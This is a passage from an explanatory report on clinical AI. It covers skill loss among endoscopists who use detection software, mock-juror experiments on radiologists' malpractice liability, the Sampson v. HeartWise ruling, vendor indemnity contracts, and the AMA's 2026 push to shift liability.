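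The evidence that experienced endoscopists lose their skill permanently is therefore weak. Their skill could still fall temporarily when they switch between working with and without the software. Testing this would require following similar doctors over the same months, including some who never use the software. Neither the Polish nor the Norwegian study made this comparison.

### Doctors who never learned without it

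A trainee who has always had software drawing boxes on the screen may never learn to search the bowel by eye in the first place. In a letter printed beside the one by van de Sande and colleagues, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that trainees will look for the software's marks instead of for polyps. They add that current systems don't warn an endoscopist who has left part of the lining unexposed or withdrawn the camera too fast.

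Failing to learn a skill is harder to detect than losing one, and probably harder to correct. An experienced doctor's old records show how well she used to perform, and she may recover quickly if only her habits have slipped. A trainee has no earlier level to compare with or return to.

There is little evidence on whether this happens. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, a meta-analysis of randomised trials, compares detection with and without the software. That comparison measures how much the software helps less experienced doctors but not what they learn from using it.

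The results from the seven less experienced doctors in Norway come closer to a test. These doctors found more polyps with the software, but after it was gone, their odds of finding one were about the same as at the start, after adjusting for differences between patients (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Apparently, neither using the software nor some 17 months of further practice had produced a lasting improvement. Pedersen and colleagues cite research estimating that doctors need to perform 325 colonoscopies on men and 539 on women to reach an adequate detection rate, so at least some of the seven might have been expected to improve.

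The trial can't show whether the software slowed their learning, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase and no comparable group trained without the software. All seven had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so it provides no evidence about complete beginners.

### Who could keep the skill up

Suppose the camera passes over 100 adenomas. The software marks 90 of them, and the endoscopist would find 80% without it. With the software on, she confirms the 90 and, if the other ten are no harder for her to find than the rest, finds eight of those, for a total of 98. If her own detection rate falls to 60%, she still finds 96. A hospital that monitored only examinations with the software would hardly notice the change. But she would now miss four of the ten adenomas the software doesn't mark, instead of two, and if a fault or a cyberattack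 shut the software down, she would find 60 adenomas instead of 80.

A hospital that relies on endoscopists to catch the software's misses has a problem if using the software makes them worse at finding those misses. The World Endoscopy Organization's consensus statement, *The Legal and Ethical Framework for AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* (2025), makes clinicians responsible for using AI in line with clinical standards and the manufacturer's instructions. A doctor could do all of that and still lose the ability to check the software. The legal standard of care may not protect patients either, because courts could expect less of a reasonable endoscopist if most endoscopists' unaided skill declined.

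An endoscopist probably couldn't detect a loss of skill herself. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, she would need about 820 unaided examinations before it and as many after. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 before and 34 after. A hospital is better placed than any one doctor to notice a decline and act on it, because it can combine the results of all its endoscopists and it controls the rota and the software.

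Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals audit performance with and without AI separately, and schedule periods of routine work or simulation with the AI off. In the Polish study, doctors still did almost half of their examinations without the software after it arrived, but their unaided detection fell. If the software caused that fall, unaided sessions alone don't preserve the skill, at least not while doctors keep using the software on other days.

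Feedback might make those sessions more useful. The software could run silently during an unaided examination and show the doctor afterwards what it would have marked, though a polyp she had missed might then require a second procedure. Testing doctors on recorded videos would avoid that problem, and no patient would have to go without the software so that a doctor could practise. A hospital could show every endoscopist the same videos, with polyps whose positions it already knows, and would need far fewer cases than it would to measure each one's detection rate during real examinations. The test would check whether a doctor notices polyps, but not whether she handles the camera well enough to bring them into view.

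*Curriculum for safe and effective use of artificial intelligence in endoscopy*, by Mori, Kopylov and colleagues, sets out the position of the European Society of Gastrointestinal Endoscopy. The society wants endoscopists to have basic competence in standard procedures before they use AI, and it wants someone to monitor measures such as the adenoma detection rate before, during and after AI is introduced. If the results are bad, a centre may consider withdrawing the software. The society also suggests that doctors might need to work without AI for a period to see how it has affected them. It makes no recommendation on when trainees should start using AI, because the evidence is too limited.

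The society states in a disclaimer that its position statements are not rules and do not set a legal standard of care, so a hospital can ignore the advice on monitoring without breaching any of the society's requirements. European law does impose some duties to train the people who oversee AI, which a later section covers.

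## Experiments on blame and responsibility

Doctors and hospitals act partly on what they expect a court to decide, so malpractice law can influence how they use AI before many courts have ruled on it. Malpractice suits often take years, and most end in a settlement instead of a verdict. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, note that real negligence cases involving medical AI are still too few to study.

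Researchers write a short fictional lawsuit, vary a detail such as whether the software found the problem, and ask members of the public to judge the doctor. Their answers matter even for suits that never reach a jury. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) point out in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* that both sides negotiate a settlement with the likely verdict in mind.

These mock jurors answer a questionnaire online, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and discuss the case. The percentages are therefore poor forecasts of real verdicts. The differences between versions of a case are more informative, because each mock juror reads a randomly chosen version.

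### Overruling software that was right

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by the psychologist Michael Bernstein and published in *NEJM AI*. More than 1,300 people judged fictional lawsuits against a radiologist. In one case, the radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died.

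One of the five groups read nothing about AI. The other four read that the radiologist worked with an AI system that either found the abnormality or missed it too. Some of these participants also learned how often the system was wrong. The table gives results for the brain bleed.

| What the mock jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
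| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned its error rate | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Bernstein calls the increase when the AI was right an "AI penalty". There is less evidence that a radiologist is protected when the AI makes the same mistake. The drop from 56% to 50% could easily be due to chance, since each group had at most about 270 people.

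Telling jurors the AI's error rate made a larger difference. According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), jurors were less likely to side with the patient if they learned either the false omission rate (the share of the AI's "normal" results that are wrong) or the false discovery rate (the share of its flags that are wrong).

Bernstein suspects that people think of AI as magic, and that they have more sympathy for a radiologist who contradicts it once they know it makes mistakes. This is plausible when the AI flagged the bleed, but it doesn't explain the fall from 50% to 33%, which occurred when the radiologist and the AI agreed. Jurors who knew the AI's false omission rate was low may instead have concluded that the bleed was hard to see, since a system that rarely misses one had missed it too.

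The false discovery rate matters because, as with the sepsis alerts, most flags can be wrong even when the software is good. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a bleed, and the AI correctly classifies 90% of scans both with and without a bleed. It flags 45 scans with a bleed and 95 without, so 68% of its flags are false. A radiologist would have to overrule the software about twice for every flag she agrees with. A juror who hears only about the one flag that was right can't know how often the others are wrong.

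The right figure to give a jury also depends on how common bleeds are at the hospital, so a developer's published rate could mislead jurors in either direction.

### Reading the scan twice

Bernstein's team then tested whether a different workflow would reduce the penalty, and published the results in *Nature Health* in March 2026. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) describes the case. A 50-year-old patient came to the emergency department with signs of a stroke. The doctor wanted to give t-PA, which dissolves clots but can make bleeding worse, and first ordered a CT scan to rule out a bleed. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleeding. The patient got the drug and suffered irreversible brain damage.

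The 282 participants first read that radiologists must use the care, skill and knowledge that radiologists ordinarily use. They then read one of two versions of the case:

- **Single reading.** The radiologist read the scan once, already knowing that the AI had flagged it. Of 142 participants, 106 (75%) sided with the patient.
- **Double reading.** The radiologist read the scan without the AI, then again after seeing its result, and reached the same conclusion both times. Of 140 participants, 74 (53%) sided with the patient.

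The difference is 22 percentage points, and the counts imply a 95% confidence interval of about 11 to 33. In *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*, Carey compares the 53% with the 56% who sided with the patient when there was no AI. This suggests that double reading removes most of the penalty, but the comparison is loose because this experiment had no group without AI and the 56% matches the figure from the earlier study.

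The effect on verdicts could be larger than 22 percentage points. If a court drew 12 jurors at random from these participants, a majority would side with the patient before deliberating in about 94% of juries for the single reading and 47% for the double reading. Deliberation could change that, but the difference would matter a good deal to an insurer deciding whether to settle.

The radiologist overruled the AI in both versions, so Carey's suggestion that jurors were punishing radiologists who seemed to accept the AI's finding without scrutiny can't be right as it stands. The second reading didn't help the patient in this story. Jurors may have taken the first reading as proof that the radiologist had formed an independent opinion, but the study did not investigate their reasons.

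Reading without the AI first might help real patients, and Bernstein and his colleagues expect it to reduce automation bias. In Everett's trial, though, doctors who gave their own answers first were no more accurate than those who saw the AI's analysis first, so a workflow that impresses jurors may not prevent errors.

In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein acknowledges that a second reading takes longer and says each practice has to weigh the extra time against the legal benefit. Ben Strong, chief medical officer of the radiology company vRad, told Carey that an average radiologist faces at least one malpractice claim per 100,000 studies, or about one every seven years. If a second look added one minute per study, it would add nearly 1,700 hours over 100,000 studies, which is most of a working year. The radiologist would be better protected against one claim,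 and only if that claim concerned something the AI had flagged.

A practice could reduce the cost by looking at a scan again only when the radiologist's and the AI's readings differ. At vRad, the AI's result is used only after the radiologist has signed the report, so it can't influence the first opinion. A language model checks whether the report mentions a critical finding, and the company compares this with the AI's reading of the scan. If they differ, a second radiologist reviews the case and can send it back to the first, who decides whether to change the report. But a jury might judge a radiologist who declined to change a wrong report, despite the AI's different reading and a colleague's doubts, more harshly than the radiologist in either version of the *Nature Health* case.

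### Following or rejecting advice about treatment

The radiologists in these lawsuits had missed something. A doctor choosing a treatment may instead have to decide whether to follow AI advice that departs from standard care. Legal scholars had warned that malpractice law, which favours customary practice, would discourage doctors from following such advice.

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues ran an experiment with about 2,000 US adults. Participants read about a doctor who is treating a woman with ovarian cancer and consults the hospital's AI system about the dose of a chemotherapy drug. The system recommends either the standard dose (900 mg every three weeks) or an unusual one (4,500 mg). The doctor either follows the recommendation or gives the other dose, and the patient is harmed in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

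Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2023 and added two German samples. In Germany, judges rely heavily on medical experts whom the court appoints, so the opinions of German doctors say more about likely rulings there than those of laypeople. The table gives the average ratings. Higher ratings mean less risk of liability. (The paper prints one of the doctors' ratings as 60.07, evidently a misprint for 6.07.)

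| Who judged | Standard dose, as AI advised | Standard dose, against AI advice | Unusual dose, as AI advised | Unusual dose, against AI advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US public, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| US public, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German public | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German doctors | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

Among decisions about the same dose, the AI's support added 1.22 points in 2020, whichever dose it was, while choosing the standard dose added only 0.68. Americans apparently thought a doctor's agreement with the software mattered more than her agreement with ordinary practice. A doctor was therefore safer following conventional advice from the AI and gained no protection by rejecting unusual advice.

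The pattern held up three years later, as Tacconelli and colleagues emphasise, but it was much weaker. The AI's support raised ratings by 0.42 points in the 2023 US sample, about a third of the earlier effect. Tobia and colleagues had predicted that the incentive to accept AI advice would grow as AI became more common. The later result doesn't support that prediction, but it doesn't clearly refute it, because the effect of choosing the standard dose also fell, from 0.68 to 0.29. A difference in the samples or the wording of the question may therefore have compressed all the ratings.

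German doctors judged their fictional colleague more leniently than laypeople did, and rated following unusual advice as highly as following standard advice. German laypeople gave more weight to the standard dose than to the AI's support. These judgements all concern a single cancer case. The German doctors worked at academic hospitals, so they may not represent the experts that courts appoint.

Every version of the story also begins after the harm has happened. A doctor who is deciding what to do has to consider two probabilities:

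$$P(\text{liable}) = P(\text{harm}) \times P(\text{liable, given harm}).$$

Suppose a doctor thinks the AI's advice is wrong. Following it would harm the patient 10% of the time, and a jury would then find against her 40% of the time, so her risk of being found liable would be 4%. Rejecting it would harm the patient only 4% of the time, so even if a jury then found against her 60% of the time, her risk would be 2.4%. In this example, the better choice for the patient is also legally safer for the doctor. The incentive to follow the AI matters most when the doctor is unsure, which is also when her own check would be most valuable.

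### When the file keeps the AI's result

Experiments with mock jurors can show what a doctor has reason to fear, but they can't measure how that fear affects her work. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023) tried to measure this effect directly in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. The first session had no AI. In the other three, they saw results they believed came from AI programs, but the researchers had written them and made 12 of the 90 wrong.

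In one session the radiologists were told that the AI's results would not be saved, and in another that they would stay in the patient's file. The table shows how often the radiologists made the wrong decision on the 12 X-rays that the AI got wrong.

| Session | AI wrongly said "abnormal" (8 X-rays) | AI wrongly said "normal" (4 X-rays) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 51.4% | 2.7% |
| AI result not saved | 80.5% | 26.7% |
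| AI result saved | 86.0% | 33.0% |

The wrong advice itself caused most of the added errors. Saving the AI's results increased unnecessary follow-ups by a further 5.5 points and missed cancers by 6.3 points, although only the first difference was statistically significant. Both changes were toward the AI's answer, whereas fear of missing a cancer alone should have led radiologists to order more scans even when the AI's result was normal. Bernstein and colleagues assume that agreeing with the AI looks safer when its result is on record.

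The analysis included only five radiologists, because the sixth had seen through the cover story. Five people reading eight X-rays make 40 decisions per session, so a 5.5-point difference amounts to about two decisions. The radiologists also knew that no real patient could sue them. A real lawsuit might have a stronger effect on their behaviour, but this experiment can't establish how strong.

A hospital could remove this incentive by deleting the AI's results, but then a patient whose cancer the radiologist missed would lose evidence that the software had found it. The hospital would also lose the data it needs to measure how often its radiologists and the software are wrong.

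### Four statements of responsibility

In *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, a trial published in July 2026, Liu and Wu varied what doctors read about their own responsibility. They analysed results from 96 licensed doctors in China, 24 in each of four groups. Each doctor diagnosed five easy and five difficult written cases adapted from the country's medical licensing examination.

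For each case, the doctor gave a diagnosis and rated her confidence in it. She then saw a diagnosis and reasoning from GPT-5.2, a language model. If the two diagnoses agreed, she went on to the next case. If they differed, she could change hers. The groups received different statements:

- **Control.** Nothing about responsibility.
- **Full responsibility.** The doctor alone was responsible for the final diagnosis, whether or not AI was involved.
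- **Equal responsibility.** The doctor and the AI system shared responsibility equally.
- **Dynamic responsibility.** When the doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, a prompt told her to verify the information actively and take responsibility for the final decision. Liu and Wu's protocol adds that this group also saw how confident the AI was.

"Dynamic" therefore refers to when the reminder appeared. Responsibility did not pass back and forth between the doctor and the machine.

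| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control (95% confidence interval) | Confidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 59.2% | – | 0.15 |
| Full | 59.6% | +0.4 points (−8.9 to +9.8) | 0.19 |
| Equal | 49.6% | −9.6 points (−19.9 to +0.7) | 0.38 |
| Dynamic | 71.7% | +12.5 points (+4.3 to +20.7) | 0.04 |

The confidence gap is the difference between how confident doctors were and how often they were right. A doctor who was 80% confident on average but right only 60% of the time would have a gap of 0.20. The gap was significantly larger in the equal group than in the control group. The equal group was also less accurate, but that difference could be due to chance.

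The dynamic group's gain is unlikely to be due to chance in the random assignment, even allowing for the number of comparisons, but it was only one and a quarter more correct answers out of ten. Its cause is less clear, because those doctors got a reminder of their responsibility, an instruction to check and a display of the AI's confidence, while the control group got none of these. The confidence cues in Qazi's second trial raised doctors' scores without any statement about responsibility. The confidence display could therefore account for much of Liu and Wu's result. A better test would give one group only the confidence display and another only an instruction to check again.

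Liu and Wu suggest that the equal group may have suffered from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to make less effort when others share the responsibility. They did not measure how responsible the doctors felt, and their other results fit this explanation poorly. Compared with the control group, doctors in both the equal and dynamic groups changed their diagnoses more often, reported a lower cognitive load and gave themselves less of the credit. Yet the equal group had the lowest accuracy and the dynamic group had the highest. The dynamic group must have been better at choosing when to change an answer, and knowing the AI's confidence would help them do this.

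Liu and Wu take the full-responsibility result as evidence that liability pressure alone may not overcome cognitive biases. But doctors generally expect to be responsible for their decisions, so this group may have learned nothing new from the statement. The equal-responsibility statement described an arrangement that hardly exists, since an AI system can't pay compensation or lose a licence. The experiment doesn't show how doctors would behave if a hospital or developer had to pay half of the damages.

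There are other reasons for caution. The session took about ten minutes, according to ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), the trial's entry in a public registry. The doctors therefore had less than a minute per case to read it, make a diagnosis and consider the AI's reasoning, and they could not examine a patient or order tests. They also knew which statement they had received and could probably guess what the researchers hoped to see.

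The trial was registered in June 2026, almost five months after it ended. Liu and Wu say they had filed their plan on another platform before collecting data, but in their protocol they say only that they filed it before the formal analysis. The journal's editor accepted the late registration because the risk of bias seemed low, but advised readers to assess the claims carefully. The group sizes are also slightly odd. After nine of the 105 doctors failed attention checks, exactly 24 remained in each of the four groups, which would happen only about once in a thousand trials with the simple randomisation described in the paper. The platform probably filled each group to a fixed size, which needn't bias the result but differs from the reported method.

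Even if the result holds up, the prompts might lose their effect in daily use. Liu and Wu acknowledge that alert fatigue could set in, and a doctor who disagrees with software many times a day would see the same reminder each time.

### Whether fear of blame makes doctors check

A doctor who worries about blame can protect herself by checking the AI's output or by agreeing with it. Agreeing is quicker, and mock jurors tended to judge doctors more kindly when they agreed with the AI. A jury can credit a doctor for checking only if there is some evidence of it, such as a separate first reading.

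At the hypothetical hospital with 140 flagged scans, a radiologist who correctly overrules the 95 false flags gets no legal benefit, because nobody sues over a correct report. If she wrongly overrules one of the 45 real bleeds, most mock jurors would side with the patient. Her legally safest course is to accept all 140 flags. A stroke patient with a false flag could then go without a drug that might have prevented lasting disability. The mock jurors never judged a radiologist who had followed a false flag, but Tobia's results suggest they might be lenient, since she would have done what the software advised.

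The evidence on what doctors do is mixed. In some of the older studies Goddard reviewed, people whom the experimenters held accountable were more vigilant. Bernstein's radiologists moved slightly towards the AI when its results stayed on file, and Liu and Wu's statement of full responsibility made no measurable difference. These findings may be compatible, because a doctor's response probably depends on what she expects others to examine. Agreeing with the AI protects her if she expects them to compare her answer with the AI's, but she is better protected by checking the AI's answer if she expects them to ask how she reached her own.

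The hospital has more influence over this than the doctor, because it decides what the record includes and whether she sees the AI's result before forming her own view. It could save her first opinion and ask for a brief reason when she overrules the software. It could also ask for a reason in a sample of cases where she agrees, since asking only about disagreements would make agreeing even easier.

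## American courts, contracts and the push to move liability

The mock jurors in those experiments judged a single doctor. In a real lawsuit, the patient usually sues several people and companies, and a judge may dismiss the claims against some of them before a jury hears the case. American courts have decided few cases about software that contributed to a patient's injury, but a well-known one comes from Alabama.

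### A heart screening in Albertville

In December 2014, Lowell Sampson died at 56 of a congenital heart defect, and his family wanted to know whether they had inherited it. His daughter, a nurse, recommended a HeartWise clinic. His son Josh, then 29, went to one in Albertville, Alabama, the following August. The Alabama Supreme Court's May 2023 opinion, available on Justia as *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, describes what happened.

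The clinic belonged to Isaac Health, a company owned by two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor. It had licensed a screening program from HeartWise, a company in Austin, Texas. Clinic staff carried out up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to Austin, where HeartWise staff entered them into software that compared them with built-in protocols and produced a report labelling each result "normal" or "abnormal". No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report.

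One of the tests was a limited ultrasound of the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The clinic's sonographer took the measurements, and the report listed them as normal. Saylor testified that he didn't believe the images had gone to HeartWise, and that nobody had interpreted them before Josh died. He had read Josh's electrocardiogram himself and found it normal. A cardiologist who testified for the family said the tracing was so poor that he would have asked for another.

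In September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Josh and his mother. According to his mother, she advised him to lose weight, exercise and stop using tobacco, and in effect told him he was healthy. He collapsed and died 17 days later. The autopsy found hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a congenital condition that thickens the heart muscle.

His widow, Alicia, sued HeartWise, Isaac Health and both doctors for negligence, and also sued the two companies for fraud. The trial judge granted every defendant summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial. The Supreme Court reversed part of that ruling.

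| Claim | Result on appeal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, clinic and doctors | Revived | They had never asked the judge to dismiss it |
| Negligence, HeartWise | Dismissal upheld | Several, described below |
| Fraud, HeartWise | Revived | There was evidence that its website helped persuade Josh to go |
| Fraud, clinic | Dismissal upheld | Josh saw the sign and brochure there only after arriving for his appointment |

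### Why the negligence claim against HeartWise failed

Alicia's lawyers argued that HeartWise owed Josh a duty of care because a mistake in its report could foreseeably injure a patient. They relied on an earlier case in which a hotel vending machine had electrocuted a child. The court had let a jury decide whether the distributor was responsible, even though the distributor's contract was with the hotel and not the child's family.

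The court thought HeartWise's position was different. Under the licence, Isaac Health "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care". HeartWise had agreed to supply the software, enter the data correctly and send back the report, while the doctors were responsible for interpreting scans, making diagnoses and referring patients to specialists. The court accepted that a mistake in the report could injure a patient. But HeartWise would have been responsible only if it had entered data wrongly or used inaccurate protocols. Alicia's complaint alleged that HeartWise had misread Josh's tests and failed to diagnose him, not that it had made either of those mistakes.

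She also had no evidence of either kind of mistake. Neither of her experts testified that the report should have flagged a problem. The cardiologist said the program was built for people in their fifties, that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it, and that this was not HeartWise's fault. On appeal, Alicia argued that HeartWise had designed the program badly, but her complaint hadn't alleged that and her experts hadn't testified to it. Finally, she described errors in medical care, which fall under a state malpractice law that she had conceded didn't apply to HeartWise.

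Summaries of the case tend to simplify it. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that the developer, HeartWise, escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors. That was only one of several reasons, and HeartWise still had to defend the fraud claim. *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI* (Mello and Guha, 2024) says that the software "wrongly classified" Josh as normal, though nobody had shown that the classification was wrong. It also says that the claim against the doctors could go to trial because of the allegation that they should have scrutinised the software's output, but the court revived the claim on procedural grounds and did not consider what the doctors should have done.

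The licence helped HeartWise mainly as evidence of what each party had agreed to do. It would have helped much less if an expert had found an error in HeartWise's protocols.

### What the decision leaves open

The court didn't decide whether the doctors were negligent, whether HeartWise's advertising was false or whether the advertising contributed to Josh's death. Three of the nine justices dissented in part. One of them would have dismissed the fraud claim too, because Josh had answered "Sister" to a question on the clinic's form about how he had heard of HeartWise. The ruling binds only Alabama's courts.

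The ruling's implications for newer software are even less clear. HeartWise's program sorted measurements that people had taken. A model that reads the ultrasound images itself would do work that the court assigned to the doctors, and a judge might give less weight to a clause that leaves the final decision to doctors.

The licence also made the clinic responsible for interpreting the ultrasound images, but this didn't ensure that anyone would do it, and on Saylor's account nobody there had. The clinic had the report, which read "normal", and HeartWise had the measurements without the images.

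### What patients have to prove

According to Mello and Guha, the court in *Lowe v. Cerner* upheld a claim that a hospital ordering system had a defective screen, which led doctors to believe they had scheduled something for a patient when they hadn't. A clause giving doctors the final decision would be a weak defence here, because the doctors had made their decision and the screen misled them about whether it had taken effect. A confusing screen is also easier to show a jury than a fault inside a predictive model.

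Mello and Guha of Stanford University reviewed 803 court cases and studied 51 decisions about physical injuries involving AI or other software, some outside medicine. Patients mostly sued over software that managed care or resources, that doctors consulted when making decisions, or that was inside devices such as infusion pumps. The survey leaves out suits that settled, so it can't show how often patients win. It is more useful for showing where claims run into difficulty.

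| Defendant | What the patient must usually prove | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | A specific defect, often with a safer alternative design, that caused a foreseeable injury | The patient can't see how the software reached its output |
| Hospital | Careless installation, maintenance or use of the software, or negligence by an employee | The fault may lie in the software and not in how the hospital ran it |
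| Physician | That following or rejecting the output was unreasonable by the standards of the specialty | A model may fail for one group of patients without the doctor having reason to know |

To prove a defect, the patient has to show how and why the error happened, not just that the output was wrong. This requires access to the software and an expert who can explain it. Many courts have also been reluctant to apply product liability to software because it isn't a tangible object. In one case outside medicine, a court dismissed design claims, reasoning that algorithms aren't products and that liability might infringe free speech. Other courts have let negligence claims against developers proceed.

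Under a doctrine called preemption, federal law can also block certain state-law claims by patients over some devices that the FDA has already reviewed. This gives some makers a defence that they wouldn't have for software exempt from FDA review.

Claims against hospitals can be simpler, since a jury can decide whether a hospital should have installed a software update without understanding how a model works internally. In *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta*, patients alleged that the hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. They could sue for ordinary negligence instead of malpractice because the software managed administrative functions.

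Mello and Guha also found that courts don't clearly distinguish AI from traditional software. A ruling about a program with fixed rules could therefore affect a later case about a language model, even though a patient would find it much harder to identify a specific defect in the model.

### Disclaimers and indemnities

Developers use contracts to limit what they may have to pay. In KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (2026), a clinician who uses AI tools in psychiatry describes clicking "I agree" on a software update without reading the terms. Typical terms include "Not intended to diagnose, treat, or prevent any disease." The clinician concludes that such terms put the liability on the user.

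The developer's terms don't normally cancel a patient's claim against the developer, because the patient never agreed to them. But they help the developer argue that the doctor shouldn't have relied on the output, and they may prevent the doctor from recovering her own losses from the developer.

A disclaimer can also conflict with the developer's advertising. HeartWise said in its brochure that its assessment "eliminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", but told the court that its program was a screening tool that did not diagnose. The fraud claim that survived concerned the advertising on its website. A developer that promises diagnosis in its advertising may have to defend that advertising to a jury, even if its terms disclaim diagnosis.

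In an indemnity clause, one party agrees to cover the other's legal losses. The clause takes effect after a verdict or settlement and moves the cost between the companies that signed the contract. Mello and Guha recommend that developers pay for errors in a model's output and hospitals pay for errors that come from poor deployment or misuse. NSO, a company that arranges malpractice insurance for nurses, advises buyers in its slide presentation *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* to bargain for an indemnity, adequate insurance for the developer and an agreement that disclaimers in the terms of use won't apply.

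Hospital systems are better placed than small practices to get such terms. In early 2024 Mello and Guha described a buyer's market, with many developers competing for hospital contracts and patient data. A hospital system can use that competition to negotiate, but a psychiatrist with her own practice can usually only accept the vendor's terms or do without the tool. Even hospitals may meet resistance. The law firm ArentFox Schiff says in *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* that vendors may resist broad indemnities, especially if they use a client's data to improve models for other clients.

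### One claim under two contracts

Suppose a hospital uses software that recommends doses of a blood thinner. Because of a bug, it bases a patient's dose on a three-month-old kidney test, even though the record has a newer one. The vendor has released a fix, but the hospital hasn't installed it. A doctor accepts the dose without looking at the test results, and the patient has a brain bleed.

A jury awards the plaintiff $1 million. It assigns 50% of the fault to the vendor, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the doctor. The hospital employs the doctor and pays the doctor's share, so the vendor and the hospital each owe $500,000.

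Under the first contract, the hospital must indemnify the vendor against any claim arising from clinical use of the software. Under the second, the vendor must cover all losses caused by wrong output, except those caused by the hospital's poor deployment. The table leaves out legal fees.

| | Owed to the patient | Final cost, first contract | Final cost, second contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | $500,000 | $0 | $700,000 |
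| Hospital, including the doctor's share | $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $300,000 |

In the first case, the hospital reimburses the vendor for everything. Courts often read such clauses narrowly when they would make one company pay for another's negligence, so the hospital might contest the clause. If the hospital lost, the vendor would have little financial reason, apart from protecting its reputation, to find its next bug quickly.

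The second contract gives the vendor a reason to fix bugs and the hospital a reason to install the fixes. But they could still disagree about who pays the doctor's $200,000. The vendor would probably argue that accepting a dose without looking at the kidney tests was misuse, and if it won, each would pay $500,000.

The patient receives $1 million in both cases, provided that everyone can pay. If the vendor is a start-up with no money or insurance, the hospital's indemnity is worthless. The patient can still collect the whole award from the hospital in states that make each defendant liable for all of it, but she gets only $500,000 in states where each defendant owes just its own share.

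Neither contract changes much for the doctor, who may never have seen it. She is still a defendant in a lawsuit, even though her employer pays.

### The dispute of autumn 2026

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US physicians, wants legislators to change who is liable. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, had already told TechNation that making the end user solely liable for an algorithm's output "seems misguided", because the developer or the organisation that bought the software is often better placed to reduce the risk. The AMA had also asked the White House to support limits on physicians' liability for AI errors.

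In October 2026 the American Medical Association set out a more detailed position. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* (Kallur) describes its non-binding guidance of 13 October on AI that performs clinical functions. The guidance would assign accountability according to each party's authority, control, knowledge of the risks and ability to prevent harm. The association followed this with a brief on liability on 29 October. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the brief argues physicians shouldn't have to stand between AI and patient harm when much of the tool's development and deployment is outside their control. The brief gives physicians, developers and health care organisations separate responsibilities. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that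 it also targets vendors' indemnification clauses.

On 9 November the AMA's House of Delegates, its policymaking body, adopted a policy of seeking new laws. NewsBreak's *AMA Seeks Legal Protection for Doctors Who Reject AI Advice* and Bettelheim report its main points:

- If a defective AI product harms a patient, the vendor, manufacturer or distributor should be liable instead of the physician.
- If a hospital, insurer or other organisation requires the use of a particular product, it should be responsible for the harmful errors that result.
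- Physicians should have protection when they use a product as intended and it injures a patient.
- They should also have protection when they choose not to use an AI tool or decline its advice.
- AI companies should have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

The AMA gives the example of a system that makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may have no way to check what data the system used.

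Other groups have responded to related questions more than to this one. Bettelheim reports that hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor AI systems, because flaws in a "black box" are hard for a hospital to find. Hospitals may also want vendors to pay for injuries, but that is a separate demand. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, is asking the FDA to keep its current approach to evaluating devices that use generative AI and to avoid monitoring requirements that ignore a product's actual risk. That position concerns regulation and doesn't address who should compensate patients.

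Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, describes a "standoff" between health systems and the leading AI companies over who will control AI agents and take responsibility for them. He says in *The liability battle over medical AI is coming* (Tanner, 2026) that the health system is currently responsible if something goes wrong. He expects technology companies to share some liability as their tools become more autonomous, and points to one company that has already bought malpractice insurance.

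Neither Bettelheim nor Tanner quotes a lawyer who represents patients. The arguments of Alicia Sampson's lawyers suggest that such lawyers want to be able to sue everyone whose mistake could foreseeably have injured the patient. Early in a case, a patient's lawyer often doesn't know whether the fault was in the software, the data or the doctor's judgement, so a law that excludes one defendant could leave the patient with a claim against the wrong one.

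State law is already changing, though not entirely as the AMA would like. Pitts and Hennessy (2026), in *What To Expect From Calif.'s Incoming Health AI Laws*, say that new California laws will make hospitals and clinics, as well as developers, responsible for how AI behaves in patient care.

### Whether liability should follow control

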